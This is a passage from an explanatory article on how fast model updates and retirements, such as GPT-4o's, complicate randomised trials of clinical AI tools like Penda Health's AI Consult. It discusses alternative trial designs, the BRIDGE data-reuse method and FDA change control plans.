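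The coaching may not account for all of the improvement, because Penda also revised the instructions and sped up the software in February. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a change in treatment errors as large as the one observed about 7% of the time. But the fall in unresolved warnings is hard to explain unless clinicians changed how they used the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients for their trial four days after the first study ended. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed, without knowing which officers had the tool. The adjusted result works out at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so it didn't establish a benefit. Fourteen patients died or were hospitalized in the group with the tool, and 17 in the other group.

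The investigators planned the trial on the optimistic assumption that the tool would halve failures from 2% to 1%. Co-author Bilal Mateen says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

Two features of the trial may have reduced the measured effect. Penda added incentives to follow the advice in the first study, but the investigators added none in the trial. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used the tool until a few days earlier. In the first study, clinicians with the tool gradually set off fewer red warnings on their first attempt, so they seem to have been learning from it. If officers in the comparison group had learned from the tool in the same way and kept those habits, the two groups would look more alike.

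### How quickly the model was replaced

Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of AI Consult that ran on GPT-4o. PATH (2025), the nonprofit sponsor, announced the trial in March 2025. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, announced the results on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describe what had happened to GPT-4o by then, and OpenAI's list of retirements for developers gives the shutdown date.

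| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 and 16 April 2025 | Dates of the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 models |
| 22 April to 16 July 2025 | The trial enrols patients, using GPT-4o |
| 16 December 2025 | The journal receives the paper |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT and moves users to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 |
| 26 June 2026 | The trial is published, with GPT-5.5 now current in ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o for developers and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead |

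Newer models therefore existed before the first patient enrolled. AI Consult could keep running on GPT-4o after February 2026 because OpenAI still offered the model to developers. But developers got only three months' notice of the model's final shutdown, about as long as the trial took to enrol its patients.

It is unclear which version of the model the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues call it the "May 2025 release", but enrolment began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is a mistake, perhaps for May 2024, when GPT-4o first came out.

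Enrolment took only 12 weeks of the 14 months between the first patient and publication. Most of the rest went on analysis, writing and peer review, which an observational study would have needed too. Posting the results when the paper went to the journal would have made them public six months earlier.

### What might survive an update

Error rates are the trial results least likely to hold when the model changes. Experts judged 42 of 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a new model will make different mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that scores on HealthBench, the company's own health benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. That makes fewer bad warnings likely, but a benchmark can't show how many there would be in Nairobi.

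Findings about how staff work should last longer than findings about a particular model. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a paper about schools, notes that models and screens may change quickly while functions such as giving feedback stay more stable. When testing AI Consult, Penda found that a warning sent as the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan already and found it awkward to retract. Retracting the plan would be just as awkward if a different model wrote the warning.

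However, how staff respond to advice depends partly on the model. Chen and Oberst (2025) point out in *Just Trial Once* that a tool's effect depends on how far its users trust it. The Kenyan officers, who often ignored red warnings, might follow more of them if the model were wrong less often, or fewer if it interrupted them more.

The comparison group's result may hold up longest because it doesn't involve the model. Treatment failed for only 2.0% of those patients, so no model can prevent more than about 20 failures per 1,000 patients at these clinics unless the patients or the usual care change.

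### Observational results age too

The COMPOSER study of a sepsis alert used data up to April 2023, so its results are older than those of the Kenyan trial. Similarly, results from any study of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, randomised or not, may not hold for hospitals that have moved to the second.

Software updates can cause more problems for a before-after study than for a trial. If a vendor replaces the model halfway through a trial, investigators can still compare patients with and without the tool over the same months, separately for each version. In a before-after study, all the patients treated with the new version come later than those treated with the old one, so analysts can't separate the update's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

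Observational studies can be quicker when the records already exist, but when a new version comes out, there are no records of care given with it. Researchers can immediately run the new version on old records, though this measures its accuracy and not its impact.

### Randomising during a roll-out

Penda's first study used a fast randomised design. The company was going to introduce the tool gradually anyway, so it randomised who got it first and relied on its usual records and follow-up calls. It collected all its data in 11 weeks, and OpenAI announced the results three months later.

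Cluster trials, which randomise whole wards or clinics, also suit roll-outs. So do stepped-wedge trials, in which wards start using the software at different times. An update complicates a stepped-wedge trial because the last wards to start may use only the new version. Investigators can freeze the software until the trial ends, or randomise the update as well.

How quickly a trial can be done depends mostly on the outcome it measures. Tradeoffs, an American health news organisation, describes a randomised trial of software that reads heart ultrasound scans, with 3,495 scans from one health system. Readings by human technicians needed clinically significant changes more than twice as often as the software's. Cardiologists spent nearly 20% less time on each scan that the software had read. Researchers didn't have to wait months for either outcome, but neither measures patients' health.

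Rare outcomes take much longer to study. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling 139,000 people would take over three years, which is probably longer than the time between GPT-4o's launch and its shutdown. Penda could record that many visits by consenting patients in about nine months at the rate of its first study. But if it still reached fewer than 40% of patients for follow-up, it would need about two years to collect enough outcomes.

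### Trials that swap versions

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update models under the rules of a continuing trial, with constant monitoring. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could randomise some wards to the current version and others to a candidate that had passed accuracy tests. The hospital would make the candidate the current version if it did better, and withdraw it if it crossed a preset safety limit.

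Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this kind of head-to-head comparison when developers have used another AI's scores to change a clinical system. They would accept a blinded test on stored cases and a monitored roll-out if the change is narrow and low-risk, but want a prospective study in real use if it is broad, risky and hard to reverse.

Updating a tool will usually change outcomes less than introducing it did. If a sepsis alert cut deaths from 15% to 13% and a new version cut them to 12%, a trial would need about 4,700 septic patients per group to detect the first fall and about 17,000 to detect the second. A continuing trial could therefore show whether a new version gets antibiotics to patients sooner, but it could rarely show whether each update saves lives.

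Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a way to need fewer patients. Their design, BRIDGE, is for models that flag high-risk patients for some intervention. If the old and new models would both flag a patient from the earlier trial, that patient's result can count again. Investigators then recruit mainly patients whom only the new model flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model would also flag:

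effect in everyone flagged = c × effect in those both flag + (1 − c) × effect in those only the new model flags

In one comparison of two sepsis models, the old model also flagged 64.8% of the 5% of cases that the new model rated riskiest. Suppose the intervention prevents 3 deaths per 100 patients whom both models flag, and 1 per 100 whom only the new model flags. It would then prevent about 2.3 deaths per 100 patients whom the new model flags, and most of the information needed to estimate that effect would already come from the old trial. In simulated breast-screening trials, reusing earlier trial data in this way cut enrolment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million. The saving almost disappears when the models predict different things, because they flag few of the same patients. For example, a model trained to predict cancer flagged only 2.5% of the scans that a model trained to rate breast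 density had rated high-risk.

BRIDGE assumes that patients and outcomes are comparable across the two trials, and that clinicians respond in the same way to the same recommendation, whichever model made it. The second assumption is plausible for a programme that automatically offers an extra scan to everyone flagged. It is much less plausible for AI Consult, whose users often ignored its warnings. Two language models will also rarely write the same advice. Chen and Oberst allow for changes in clinicians' trust in the tool, and set out conditions under which data from one earlier trial can give the new version's effect, or at least a range for it.

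### Change plans agreed in advance

Software updates also create a problem for regulators. If a company had to apply again for every update, it would either stop improving its product or spend much of its time on applications. In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the future changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use.

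A plan determines whether the company may sell the new version, not whether an old trial still applies to it. It does make the trial's relevance easier to judge, because it limits how far the new version can differ from the tested one and records what changed. A hospital could reasonably give more weight to an old trial if the only change since then was retraining on data from more recent patients.

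But the agreed tests are likely to measure accuracy, and *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that technical measures often fail to predict a tool's effect on care. Suppose an update raises the share of sepsis cases the alert catches from 60% to 70%. The alert also pages nurses more often, so the share of pages they answer falls from 80% to 60%. If nurses are equally likely to answer pages about septic and other patients, the share of septic patients the alert brings a nurse to falls from 48% to 42%. The update would pass a test of how many cases the alert catches, but fewer patients would benefit. To detect this, the plan would also need to make the company measure how staff respond after each major change.

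Many tools have no such plan. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Penda can test a replacement before switching, but OpenAI decides when to retire the old model.
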